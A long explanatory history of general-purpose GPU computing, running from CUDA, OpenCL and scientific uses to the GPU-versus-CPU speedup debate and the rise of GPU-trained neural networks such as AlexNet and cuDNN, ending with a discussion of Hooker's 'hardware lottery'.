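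Like CUDA, Close to Metal let programmers run computations without drawing rectangles, but it left more of the work to them. It exposed the native instructions of one particular chip, so programs written for it were hard to move to the next generation. The X1900 still had separate vertex and fragment units. AMD's first unified GPU for PCs, the Radeon HD 2900, came out in May 2007, half a year after the GeForce 8800.

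AMD chose Brook as its higher-level language, according to Dally and colleagues. It later sold its hardware and software for general computing under the name ATI Stream. Brook came from the same Stanford group whose work Nvidia had drawn on. Nickolls and colleagues considered the language a good fit for earlier GPUs, but its kernels handled each element separately, and threads could not exchange results through shared memory. Nvidia had hired Brook's main developer and built a new language around a chip that allowed this exchange. Programs for one company's cards did not run on the other's, and a common standard, OpenCL, did not appear until the end of 2008.

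## Scientific computing and the limits of the GPU's generality, 2007–2012

CUDA was of little immediate use to most computational scientists. Their programs, according to Dally and colleagues, were mostly in Fortran and ran as a single sequence of steps, while a GPU needed thousands of threads. Few people knew how to split up a scientific problem that way, so Nvidia paid for teaching. David Kirk, its chief scientist, and Wen-mei Hwu, a professor at the University of Illinois, started a graduate course there. Their lecture notes became *Programming Massively Parallel Processors*, a textbook that has gone through several editions. Nvidia also funded "CUDA Centers of Excellence" at many universities, and Kirk and Hwu supported events for other teachers, including a yearly summer school in Barcelona.

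Libraries of ready-made kernels spared scientists some of the programming. CUBLAS handled dense vectors and matrices, CUFFT Fourier transforms, and CuSparse sparse matrices. CUBLAS and CUFFT had CPU counterparts, so in principle a scientist could speed up an old program by replacing a few function calls. *Computational Physics on Graphics Processing Units* (Harju, Siro and colleagues, 2012) explains why this often failed for programs that calculate the electronic structure of materials. Between the library calls, these programs run many small routines on the same data. If those routines stay on the CPU, the program has to copy the data back and forth each time. To avoid the copying, programmers had to move many routines to the GPU even though the routines themselves took little time.

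### Molecular dynamics

Molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms in proteins, liquids and crystals, was one of the fields that benefited early from GPUs. A simulation calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. The simplest method calculates the force on each atom from every other atom, so 100,000 atoms need about 10 billion force calculations per step.

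In 2004 researchers had used drawing commands to calculate the forces between atoms. One shader wrote the force between each pair of atoms into a pixel of a square texture, and another added up each row. The program reached only about a tenth of the card's nominal speed because it read so much data for each calculation, but it was still 8 times as fast as a CPU. CUDA's shared memory removed most of these reads. A block of 256 threads can load the positions of 256 atoms and use each position 256 times before loading the next group. Harju and colleagues report that a later program of this kind came close to the card's nominal speed.

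Many forces fade quickly with distance, so most of the 10 billion calculations are unnecessary. A better program divides space into cells and looks for an atom's neighbors only in adjacent cells. It reuses the resulting list for 100 to 1,000 steps. If each atom has 200 neighbors within range, the number of force calculations drops to 20 million. Memory access becomes less regular, but programmers can sort the atoms by cell so that atoms close together in space are also close in memory.

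In tests of AMBER, a widely used program for simulating biological molecules, a few GPUs, and sometimes just one, outperformed 1,024 CPU cores. A single GPU had less arithmetic power than 1,024 cores, but the cores were spread over many computers that had to exchange data after every step. At that scale, communication took more time than the extra cores saved. The GPUs avoided most of this delay, but their memory limited the size of the molecules they could simulate.

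### OpenCL

Apple proposed OpenCL as a common alternative to Nvidia's and AMD's separate systems, and the Khronos Group, the industry consortium that maintains OpenGL, published version 1.0 in December 2008. OpenCL divides work in much the same way as CUDA but calls threads work-items, blocks work-groups, and shared memory local memory. The saxpy kernel is nearly identical:

```
__kernel void saxpy(int n, float a,
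                    __global float *x, __global float *y)
{
    int i = get_global_id(0);
    if (i < n)
        y[i] = a * x[i] + y[i];
}
```

Starting the kernel takes more code. The CPU program must find the available devices, give the kernel's source code to a driver to compile, set each argument separately and queue the kernel. In return, the same kernel can run on an Nvidia GPU, an AMD GPU or a multi-core CPU. It may not run fast on all of them, because the best group size and memory layout vary by chip.

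Nvidia also supported OpenCL, which Digital Engineering 24/7 lists among the languages for the company's next generation of chips, along with C, C++ and Fortran. In 2012 Harju and colleagues thought no system dominated GPU computing, though CUDA was perhaps ahead. They judged the peak speed of AMD's best chip to be about the same as Nvidia's, so Nvidia's lead probably came more from its software, courses and libraries than from faster arithmetic.

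### Was the GPU 100 times faster?

Researchers who moved programs to GPUs commonly reported speedups of 10 to 1,000 times, and Pennycook, Hammond and colleagues called some claims of more than 30,000 times misleading. The reported speedup depended very much on the CPU program used for comparison. *Parallel Computing Experiences with CUDA*, for example, surveyed speedups over sequential code, which uses only one of a CPU's cores.

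In June 2010, twelve Intel employees presented *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010). They ran 14 kernels, tuned for each chip, on an Nvidia GTX 280 and a four-core Intel Core i7-960 in the same computer. The GPU had 4.4 times the CPU's memory bandwidth and about 3 times its peak arithmetic speed, or more for programs that could use the GPU's extra multipliers. On average, the GPU was 2.5 times as fast.

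| Kernel | GPU speed relative to CPU | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collision detection | 15 | the GPU's texture circuits do the lookups |
| Edge-preserving image filter | 5.7 | fast circuits for exponentials |
| Saxpy | 5.3 | memory bandwidth |
| Fluid simulation | 5.0 | memory bandwidth |
| Dense matrix multiplication | 3.9 | arithmetic speed |
| Fourier transform | 3.0 | arithmetic speed |
| Image convolution | 2.8 | arithmetic speed |
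| Sparse matrix times a list | 1.9 | GPU needs more memory traffic |
| Option pricing by random sampling | 1.8 | 64-bit arithmetic |
| Tree search | 1.8 | GPU threads cannot easily exchange values |
| Histogram | 1.7 | combining partial counts |
| Ray casting | 1.6 | scattered memory reads |
| Sorting | 0.8 | small on-chip memory |
| Constraint solver for game physics | 0.5 | waiting at barriers |

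The 2.5 figure matches the geometric mean of these ratios, which is less affected by extreme values. The ordinary average is higher, at 3.6, mainly because of collision detection, where the GPU's advantage came from hardware built for graphics.

Earlier studies could get speedups of 100 by comparing the GPU with a poor CPU program. A program that uses one core of a four-core CPU can take up to 4 times as long as one that uses all four. If it also ignores the CPU's vector instructions, which work on four numbers at once, it can take up to 4 times longer again. A GPU that is 2.5 times as fast as good CPU code is then up to 2.5 × 4 × 4 = 40 times as fast as this code. Lee and colleagues found that better use of the cache made sorting and tree search another 3 to 5 times faster, and a further factor of 3 would turn 40 into 120. These factors may not all apply to any one kernel, but the fluid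 simulation roughly fits the pattern. A previous study claimed a speedup of 114, which shrank to 5 once Intel's team tuned the CPU version.

Andy Keane, Nvidia's general manager for GPU computing, replied on the company's blog. CDRinfo's *Intel Claims GPUs Are Only Up To 14 Times Faster Than CPUs* quotes much of his reply, in which he enjoyed seeing a competitor announce that Nvidia's chip was up to 14 times faster than its own. He also objected that Intel had used an older GPU. The complaint was reasonable, since bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs* (2010) dates the GPU to June 2008 and the CPU to October 2009.

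Keane's claim that Intel had run the GPU programs without any optimization is much weaker. Lee and colleagues describe how they tuned the code for both processors, and for four of the kernels they used GPU code written by Nvidia's own engineers. They also left out the time spent copying data to and from the GPU, which favored Nvidia. They did not measure energy use or programming effort.

Keane answered the main charge by listing ten programs whose users had reported speedups of 100 times or more (Feldman, 2010, in *GPU Computing II*). He conceded that not every program would gain that much. His more interesting evidence was that undergraduates at MIT had reportedly obtained more than 35 times the performance from a GPU for the same programming time. That comparison holds programming time constant and lets code quality vary, while Intel's holds code quality roughly constant. The MIT figure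 might matter more to a laboratory with an untuned program and one student to improve it, if the result held outside one class, but it is weak evidence about the chips themselves.

In *On the Limits of GPU Acceleration*, Vuduc, Chandramowlishwaran and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested three larger scientific calculations and reached a conclusion close to Intel's. One of them, the fast multipole method, estimates the forces among many particles by treating distant groups as single objects. Two GPUs ran it 60 times as fast as an untuned program on one CPU core. A tuned program on two CPUs with eight cores in total ran 55 times as fast as the same baseline, so the GPUs' speedup could be reported as 60 times or 1.1 times, depending on which CPU result was used for comparison. Across the three calculations, adding a GPU improved performance about as much as adding one or two CPUs.

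Intel was one of several funders of the Georgia Tech work, and in 2010 it was turning its unreleased graphics chip, Larrabee, into a competitor to GPUs for computing. Harju and colleagues had less at stake. In molecular dynamics, they found that GPUs were in many cases only 4 to 5 times faster than highly optimized CPU code. They suspected that reports of 100-fold gains came from comparisons with poorly optimized CPU programs, since the chips' peak speeds differed by a factor of about 5. They still considered GPUs worthwhile because they cost less in hardware and electricity for a given speed. For a well-tuned program, a typical gain in these years was 2 to 5 times, with larger gains where special circuits helped.

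### What GPUs did badly

GPUs were slowest, relative to CPUs, at steps that had to run in sequence. A single thread on a GTX 280 could execute at most one instruction every four cycles at 1.3 GHz, or 325 million a second. One core of the Core i7 ran at 3.2 GHz and could start more than one instruction per cycle, so sequential code could run ten times slower on the GPU even without waiting for memory. Branches within a warp also slowed the GPU.

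Irregular memory access wasted bandwidth. Suppose memory delivers at least 32 bytes at a time and each of a warp's 32 threads needs one 4-byte number. If the numbers are next to each other, the chip fetches 128 bytes and uses them all. If they are scattered, it may have to fetch 32 × 32 = 1,024 bytes to get the same 128, which cuts the effective bandwidth to an eighth.

When a program multiplies a sparse matrix by a vector, the positions of the matrix's nonzero entries determine which elements of the vector it needs. In Intel's tests, the vector fit in the CPU's cache but not in the GPU's 16 kilobytes of shared memory, so the GPU had to move about 2.5 times as much data, which used up most of its bandwidth advantage. *SpMV*, a 2012 Microsoft paper by Davis and Chung, found that GPU performance on this task varied greatly with tuning and with how the matrix was stored.

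The small shared memory slowed sorting too. The program sorted 32-bit numbers a few bits at a time, and handling more bits per pass required more storage. The GPU could handle only 4 bits per pass, so it needed 8 passes, while the CPU handled 8 bits and needed 4 passes.

Constraint solving, which computes the forces that keep solid objects from passing through one another, was slow because its threads had to wait for each other so often. The work is divided into batches that must finish in order, so threads wait at a barrier between batches. Each task took about 1,000 clock cycles. A barrier took a few hundred cycles on the CPU, but on the GPU a barrier across all blocks required a new kernel launch, which took several microseconds, or several thousand cycles.

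### Amdahl's law

Even a kernel that runs very fast may not speed up the program around it by much. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, gives the speedup of a whole program when only part of it becomes faster. If a fraction p of the original running time becomes s times faster, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on a CPU, and a GPU can run 95 percent of it 50 times faster. Those 95 minutes shrink to 1.9. The other 5 minutes stay the same, so the whole program takes 6.9 minutes, a speedup of about 14.5 times.

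| Share of the program on the GPU | That part runs 5 times faster | 50 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 33.6 | 100 |

In the example with a 14.5-fold speedup, doubling the GPU's speed would reduce the total time from 6.9 minutes to 5.95, while doubling the CPU's speed would reduce it to 4.4, because the CPU accounts for most of the remaining time. Scientists who had moved the easy 95 percent of a program to the GPU therefore still needed a fast CPU. The formula also assumes that moving the work takes no time. If copying data adds 3 minutes, the speedup drops from 14.5 to about 10.

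### A coprocessor started by a CPU

In all of these programs the GPU was a coprocessor, a chip that carries out work for a main processor. The CPU ran the operating system, read the files, prepared the data and started each kernel. Until 2012 a kernel on an Nvidia chip could not start another one. The Register (2012) reports that the company's GK110 chip removed this restriction and let up to 32 CPU processes send work to the GPU at once, where its predecessor had a single connection. Even on the GK110, a CPU still had to start the first kernel.

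Vuduc and colleagues calculated how this arrangement affects the running time of an equation solver that multiplies a sparse matrix by a list of numbers in every round. For a matrix of 1 billion bytes, rearranging the data into a format that suits the GPU takes 2 seconds at the speed they measured, and copying it takes 1 second. Each round then takes about 13 milliseconds on the GPU and 42 on the CPUs, a saving of 28.5 milliseconds, so the GPU makes up the 3 seconds after about 105 rounds. With these figures, the GPU would need about 390 rounds to finish the whole calculation in half the CPUs' time, though the paper gives 840. Typical problems need a few hundred rounds, and the programmer may not know the number in advance.

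The delay disappears if the program builds the matrix on the GPU. Other programmers divided the work between the CPU and the GPU. In *A Scalable High Performant Cholesky Factorization for Multicore with GPU Accelerators*, Ltaief, Tomov and colleagues did this for a standard method of solving equations. They named the huge gap between the GPU's computing power and the speed of its link to the CPU as one of the main difficulties.

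### Fermi

Scientists also wanted changes to the chip itself. AnandTech's *NVIDIA's Fermi*, based partly on an interview with Nvidia's vice president of GPU engineering, describes general computing on the G80 as an opportunistic addition to a graphics chip. Customer feedback then shaped the next two designs, the GT200 of 2008 (used in the GTX 280) and Fermi, which reached buyers in 2010.

Double precision, or 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, was the clearest example. A 32-bit number has about 7 significant decimal digits, and a 64-bit number about 16. Near 100,000, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a total of 100,000 leaves it unchanged. A simulation that does this a million times still gets 100,000 instead of 101,000. Many simulations can't tolerate such errors, although games can.

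The G80 did not support double-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's *SC09 Fermi Overview* (2009) lists 30 double-precision multiply–adds per clock cycle for the GT200 and 256 for Fermi. The GT200's double-precision peak was only about 1.5 times that of Intel's Core i7. Fermi ran double precision at half its single-precision rate, according to AnandTech, and Dally and colleagues put its double-precision peak at 750 billion operations a second. Nvidia partly reversed the priority it gave double precision years later, when AI had become the larger market.

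Fermi also had error-correcting memory. Electrical disturbances and radiation occasionally flip a stored bit. In a game this might give one pixel the wrong color for a sixtieth of a second, but in a simulation it can spoil weeks of work without anyone noticing. The hardware stores extra check bits with the data, which let it correct a single wrong bit and detect two. Large machines need this protection most, because if each GPU had one flipped bit a year, a computer with 18,688 of them would have one about every 28 minutes.

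Other additions made irregular programs less of a problem. Fermi had ordinary caches as well as shared memory, and according to Harju and colleagues, badly arranged memory access slowed it much less than it had slowed the first CUDA chips. Fermi could also run several kernels at once and copy data in both directions while it calculated. Feldman called it the first GPU that you could call general-purpose "without rolling your eyes". That is fair compared with earlier GPUs, but none of these changes made sequential code fast.

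Game players still paid for most of this. In *NVIDIA's Fermi*, a paper that Nvidia hosts on its website, Glaskowsky attributes the low price of the company's scientific products to the millions of high-end GPUs sold each year. Scientists could ask for double precision and error correction without paying to develop an entire chip.

### Titan

In November 2012, Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, took first place on the Top 500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. It had 18,688 Nvidia K20 GPUs, each paired with a 16-core AMD CPU. Dally and colleagues give its measured speed as 17.6 million billion operations a second, or about 940 billion for each GPU-CPU pair.

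The list ranks computers by Linpack, a test that solves a large system of dense linear equations. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) explains that Linpack mainly measures double-precision multiplication of dense matrices and may not predict the speed of real applications. Dense multiplication suits GPUs unusually well because it involves many calculations for each value read from memory. Supercomputer specialists later added a second test, based on the conjugate gradient method, in which memory speed matters much more. Titan's first place was good evidence that thousands of GPUs could work together reliably and multiply matrices very quickly.

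## Neural networks on graphics processors, 2004–2014

Dense matrix multiplication, the calculation that put Titan first on the supercomputer list, also makes up most of the computation in training a neural network. A few researchers began running neural networks on graphics cards in 2004, three years before CUDA was available, and within ten years GPUs were standard equipment in the field. The basic methods dated from the 1980s or earlier, and people still argue about how much of their later success came from the hardware rather than the methods themselves.

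### A layer is a matrix multiplication

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function, such as a threshold, to the sum. The results go to the next layer. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the first layer receives the brightness of every pixel, and the last has ten neurons, one for each digit.

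The 2×2 matrices multiplied earlier with drawing commands could represent a very small neural network layer and its input. Each row of A would hold one neuron's weights, and each column of B would hold one two-pixel image. In the product, 19 would be the first neuron's sum for the first image, and 50 the second neuron's sum for the second image.

To train a network, a program compares its output with the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly. The standard method, backpropagation, starts at the last layer and works backward. Take a layer with 2,500 inputs and 2,000 neurons, and therefore 5 million weights, and a batch of 128 images. Training on this batch takes three matrix multiplications:

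1. In the forward pass, the program multiplies the weights (2,000×2,500) by the inputs (2,500×128) to get the neurons' sums (2,000×128).
2. In the backward pass, it multiplies the weights, with rows and columns swapped (2,500×2,000), by the errors of this layer (2,000×128) to get the errors of the layer before (2,500×128).
3. To find the weight changes, it multiplies the errors (2,000×128) by the inputs with rows and columns swapped (128×2,500), which gives one correction per weight (2,000×2,500).

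Each multiplication takes 2,000 × 2,500 × 128 = 640 million multiply-adds, or 1.92 billion for all three. The remaining work is small by comparison. The program applies the curve to 256,000 sums and adds 5 million corrections to the weights.

Batch size determines the arithmetic intensity, because the chip can use each weight once for every image in the batch. The table counts only the forward pass and assumes that the chip fetches each number once.

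| Images per batch | Multiply–adds | Numbers moved | Multiply–adds per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 million | 5.0 million | 1 |
| 16 | 80 million | 5.1 million | 16 |
| 128 | 640 million | 5.6 million | 115 |
| 1,000 | 5 billion | 9.5 million | 526 |

With one image at a time, memory speed limits the calculation, as it does for saxpy. The G80 needed about 8 multiply–adds per number read from memory to reach its peak speed, so a batch of 16 images would be enough in principle. But training in batches updates the weights less often, so it may need more passes through the data. For this reason, several early GPU programs updated the weights after every image, which left much of the chip's arithmetic speed unused.

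### Networks as drawing commands, 2004–2006

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used a graphics card to find text in pictures. Their network examined an 11-by-11-pixel window around each pixel and decided whether that pixel belonged to a letter. Each hidden layer (a layer between input and output) had 30 neurons, so the first needed only 3,630 multiply–adds per window, but the program had to repeat them for every pixel. Oh and Jung collected many windows into the columns of one matrix and multiplied it by the weights in the usual way, by drawing a rectangle.

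Running the network on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro took about a twentieth of the time it took on the CPU. Creating the textures took nearly nine-tenths of the GPU's time, and the multiplication took less than 6 percent. The factor of 20 is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report which CPU was used or how well the CPU program was tuned. The GPU ran the network but did not train it.

A year later, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard moved the training to the card as well, in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*. Buck was the main developer of Brook, and the other two worked at Microsoft Research, where training a handwriting recognizer could take three weeks or more. Their test network had one hidden layer and was trained to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels. About twenty shaders did the forward pass, the backward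 pass and the weight updates. The weights stayed on the card, and the CPU sent images in groups of 1,000.

The table gives the training speed of their own program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, then the speedups from using Intel's math library on the same CPU and from using each of two graphics cards.

| Hidden neurons | CPU, images per second | Intel's library | GeForce 6800 Ultra | Radeon X800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
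| 200 | 500 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 600 | 165 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 7.0 |

The Radeon was fastest, but its results were unusable, with about twice the CPU's error rate after training. It calculated with 24-bit numbers, and training adds many tiny changes to each weight, some too small to register at that precision. The Radeon gave the same answers as the CPU when running an already trained network, because 24 bits were enough for that.

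The GeForce trained networks as accurately as the CPU and up to 3.3 times as fast. Compared with Intel's library, it was only 1.5 times as fast, and on the smallest network it was slower. Steinkraus and colleagues were still enthusiastic because they expected the gap to grow. They said special neural-network hardware typically ended "in disaster" because of cost, obsolescence and poor software. A high-end graphics card, by contrast, cost $200 to $500, and its successor would run the same code faster.

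Simard then worked with Kumar Chellapilla and Sidd Puri on convolutional networks, which were better at reading documents but slower to train. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes a small patch of the image as input, and the same set of weights, called a filter, applies to every patch. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006), the three turned this operation into a matrix multiplication too, by copying each patch into its own row of a matrix.

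Here a filter of 2 by 2 weights looks for places where a picture changes from dark on the left to bright on the right:

```
Image       Patches as rows     Filter as a column
0 0 9       0  0  0  0          -1
0 0 9       0  9  0  9           1
0 0 9       0  0  0  0          -1
            0  9  0  9           1
```

Multiplying the four rows by the column gives 0, 18, 0, 18, so the filter detects the edge in the two right-hand patches. The copying takes more memory, because the image's 9 pixels become 16 numbers. The center pixel appears four times because all four patches contain it.

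With this change and a fast matrix library, the CPU trained convolutional networks 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast as before. A GPU version, written as pixel shaders, was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the original program. Most of the gain therefore came from rewriting the problem, and the GPU added only about another third. These networks take so much computing for their size partly because they reuse weights. In an example from the paper, which OpenGenus summarizes, the convolutional layers hold only 6,430 of the network's 133,780 weights, but the program applies them at every position in the image.

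### Larger networks with CUDA, 2009–2010

The speedups in published papers rose sharply once researchers had CUDA. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained deep belief networks, which learn from unlabeled data. For large networks, their GPU program was up to 70 times as fast as a program on a dual-core CPU. They cut the training time of a four-layer network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day, which suggests a more typical factor of 20 or 30. For sparse coding, which describes each piece of data as a combination of a few basic patterns, their program was 5 to 16 times as fast as previous methods.

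Researchers in these years mostly wrote their own kernels. In the 2009 report *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, Alex Krizhevsky of the University of Toronto wrote that he had found no other implementation of the general two-dimensional convolution he needed, though he had heard secondhand that students at another university claimed a 100-fold speedup.

The next experiment tested whether sophisticated methods were necessary. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used plain layers, with no convolution, and updated the weights after every image. They trained networks with between 1.34 million and 12.11 million weights on a GTX 280 in a PC with a Core2 Quad processor. Networks that large could memorize 60,000 images, so the program rotated, stretched and warped every digit anew before each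 pass through the data, which meant the networks rarely trained on the same image twice.

Their best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35 percent. The previous records were 0.39 and 0.40 percent, both from more complicated methods. A difference of four or five digits could easily be chance, so the result doesn't prove that the plain network was better. But it matched methods that researchers had spent years refining, and the main change was its size. Among four networks of the same general shape, the error fell from 0.49 to 0.35 percent as the number of weights grew ninefold.

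Training the best network took 114.5 hours on a GPU. Cireşan and colleagues measured a 40-fold speedup for the forward and backward passes, so the same job on their CPU would have taken about six months. This comparison probably makes the GPU look more necessary than it was. They describe CPU vector instructions and multiple cores as not good enough or not easy, which suggests that their CPU program was a simple one. In Intel's tests that year, the same GPU model was only 4 to 5 times faster than a newer CPU running good code for dense matrix multiplication and saxpy. On that basis, a well-tuned program might have needed three weeks. One training run of that length is feasible, but researchers usually need many runs to find good settings.

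### AlexNet

In 2012 Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network, which others later named AlexNet, had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs. Its five best guesses did not include the right category for 15.3 percent of the test photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, a difference too large to be due to chance.

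Krizhevsky and his co-authors trained the network on two GeForce GTX 580s, gaming cards of the Fermi generation. They reported that training took five to six days but gave no figure for the speedup over a CPU. Dally and colleagues give the training time as two weeks, but the shorter figure is the better one to use because it comes from the people who ran the experiment. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky and his co-authors split most layers between the two cards and let the halves exchange results only at certain points.

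Nearly all of AlexNet's work is matrix multiplication. *Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning* (Warden, 2015) reproduces a profile of the network in which convolutional and fully connected layers took 95 percent of the time on a GPU and 89 percent on a CPU. The software computed both types of layer as matrix products.

Researchers had trained convolutional networks on GPUs before AlexNet, although people often describe it as the first. Raschka, in *Machine Learning FAQ*, lists four earlier projects, from Chellapilla's in 2006 to one by Cireşan's group in 2011. AlexNet won a difficult public contest by a wide margin, after which most computer vision researchers stopped designing feature detectors by hand and switched to neural networks.

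### Google's 16,000 cores

Google had meanwhile tried to scale up neural networks with CPUs. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabeled pictures from the internet, to see whether it would learn to detect faces without being told which pictures contained them. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. The experiment became famous because the network also learned to detect cats.

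In 2013 Adam Coates, Andrew Ng and colleagues built a comparable system from GPUs. Ng had worked on the Google project and on the deep belief networks of 2009. Their paper, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, distinguishes "scaling out" to many machines from "scaling up" with GPUs, so that each machine does more arithmetic. They did both, using a fast network to connect servers with four GPUs each. Three servers, or 12 GPUs, trained a neural network with a billion weights in a couple of days, and 16 servers trained one with more than 11 billion.

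Later accounts of this experiment give different processor counts. Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) gives two CPU cores and four GPUs, about one server's worth, and Dally and colleagues give 48 GPUs.

Dividing 16,000 cores by 12 GPUs gives 1,333 cores per GPU, but a GPU was not nearly as fast as 1,333 cores. The GTX 280 of 2008 had about three times the peak arithmetic speed of a four-core CPU, which made it equal to about 12 cores, and even a GPU several times faster would fall far short of 1,333. The cores at Google must have spent much of their time on something other than arithmetic, most likely exchanging data, as the 1,024 cores did in the AMBER tests. The experiment is therefore better evidence for running the work on a few closely connected machines than for the speed of a single GPU. It still greatly reduced the cost of the research, so that a university group, which could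 not buy a thousand servers, could do it with three.

### cuDNN

Each new generation of GPUs had different amounts of on-chip memory and worked best with different data layouts, so researchers had to keep rewriting their kernels. Nvidia released a library, cuDNN, to take over this work. In *cuDNN*, Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) compare the library with the standard linear algebra libraries that scientists had used for decades. Dally and colleagues date cuDNN to 2012, perhaps because they trace it to the software used in the Coates experiment.

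Convolution was the hardest part, as one of the paper's test layers shows. The layer takes a batch of 128 images, each 64 by 64 pixels with 96 values per pixel, and applies 128 filters of 9 by 9 pixels. Each filter covers all 96 values of each pixel, so it has 96 × 9 × 9 = 7,776 weights. It fits into an image at 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions, which makes 401,408 patches for the batch. The layer therefore multiplies a 128×7,776 matrix by a 7,776×401,408 matrix, which takes about 400 billion multiply–adds.

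The input and output images and the filters contain about 103 million different numbers, so the layer does about 3,900 multiply–adds for each. That is more than 30 times the intensity of the plain layer above with the same batch size. But if the program writes out all the patches, as Chellapilla and his colleagues did, the second matrix contains 3.1 billion numbers, 62 times as many as the original images. At 4 bytes each, they would take up 12.5 billion bytes, more memory than most cards had.

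The matrix routine in cuDNN works on one small block of the matrix at a time, so the library leaves the images as they are in main memory. When the routine reaches a block, cuDNN calculates which pixels belong in it and copies them straight into fast on-chip memory. Finding the addresses takes some extra arithmetic, but the method requires no additional main memory.

On Nvidia's Tesla K40, the layer in the example ran at 1.52 trillion operations a second, or 35 percent of the card's peak, so the forward pass took about half a second. The same code reached 51 percent of peak on the newer GTX 980 without retuning. cuDNN was between 0.8 and 2.25 times as fast as Krizhevsky's library, cuda-convnet2, and its advantage was at small batch sizes. In Caffe, a popular program for building networks, cuDNN improved performance on a standard model by 36 percent.

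The library mattered mainly because researchers no longer needed to write parallel code to train a standard convolutional network. The 36 percent gain was modest. According to Chetlur and colleagues, most entries in the ImageNet competition used GPUs by 2014.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then at Google Research, urged caution in drawing conclusions from a success like this. In her terms, an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. If she is right, GPUs sped up AI research in the 2010s and also helped determine which ideas researchers pursued.

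Hooker's main example is neural networks, which lost the lottery before they won it. By her count, researchers invented backpropagation in 1963, reinvented it twice, and combined it with convolutional networks in 1989. Most of the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. In the meantime, most AI researchers wrote programs that followed explicit rules, which LISP and Prolog made easy to write. Then, in what she calls a "hardware fluke", researchers found a new use for chips designed for video games.

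Dally and colleagues give nearly the same account from the chip makers' side. Deep learning needed algorithms, data and fast hardware. The algorithms existed by the 1980s and large collections of images by 2005, so only the hardware was missing. In this account, neural networks were always a good idea, and GPUs made them practical. Hooker would mostly agree about the past, but she doubts that the success of neural networks on GPUs shows that they are the best approach, since other ideas may still lack suitable hardware.

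Part of her technical explanation is weak. She attributes the long delay largely to the narrow channel between a CPU and its memory, which she calls terribly unsuited to matrix multiplication. But matrix multiplication reuses the same numbers many times, so a CPU's large caches help a great deal, as they did in Crow's 2004 test. CPUs of the 1990s were too slow for large networks mainly because they did too little arithmetic per second. "Fluke" is also too strong for the years after 2006, when Nvidia was deliberately adding features for general computing, though for scientists rather than for neural networks.

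What happened to rival methods is a better test of the argument. Before AlexNet, the support vector machine (SVM) was among the strongest competitors of neural networks. It separates classes using the boundary that is farthest from the nearest examples on either side. In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues considered SVMs, decision trees and several other methods for their GPU, but rejected them all because these methods accessed memory too often. They chose neural networks partly because they suited the card, which is the kind of selection Hooker describes.

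Three years later, however, SVMs were running on GPUs as well. In *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors*, Catanzaro et al. trained them 9 to 35 times as fast as LIBSVM, a widely used CPU program. Many of the speedups reported for neural networks were about as large, yet SVMs still lost to neural networks, so a good fit with the hardware was not enough to win. Neural networks also kept improving as researchers made them larger and gave them more data, and this advantage would probably have appeared on any sufficiently fast machine, if somewhat later.

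This answers only part of Hooker's argument. SVMs already had many users in 2008, and someone was willing to adapt them to the GPU. An idea that ran slowly on every available chip may have attracted neither, leaving no results to compare. Hooker concedes that it is hard to determine whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her best recent example is the capsule network, a type of image recognition network meant to handle rotated objects better. Two researchers reported in 2019 that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and other AI chips. The example shows that an unconventional idea is harder to test, but not that capsule networks would have beaten other networks if the hardware had suited both equally well.

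The evidence is clearer that GPUs influenced which kinds of neural network researchers built. In 2004 Oh and Jung listed "GPU-aware learning algorithms" as a topic for further research. Krizhevsky and colleagues divided AlexNet to fit on two cards. Training in large batches also became normal, although Steinkraus and colleagues had thought it better to update the weights after every image.

Later writers have mostly accepted the lottery and discussed what to do about it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence the design of hardware. It advises them to write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, such as those that skip zeros in a matrix, to create a market for them. This is good advice for ideas with commercial backing, but it helps less with the ones Hooker worries about, since she estimates that developing a new chip takes two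 to three years and costs $30–80 million.

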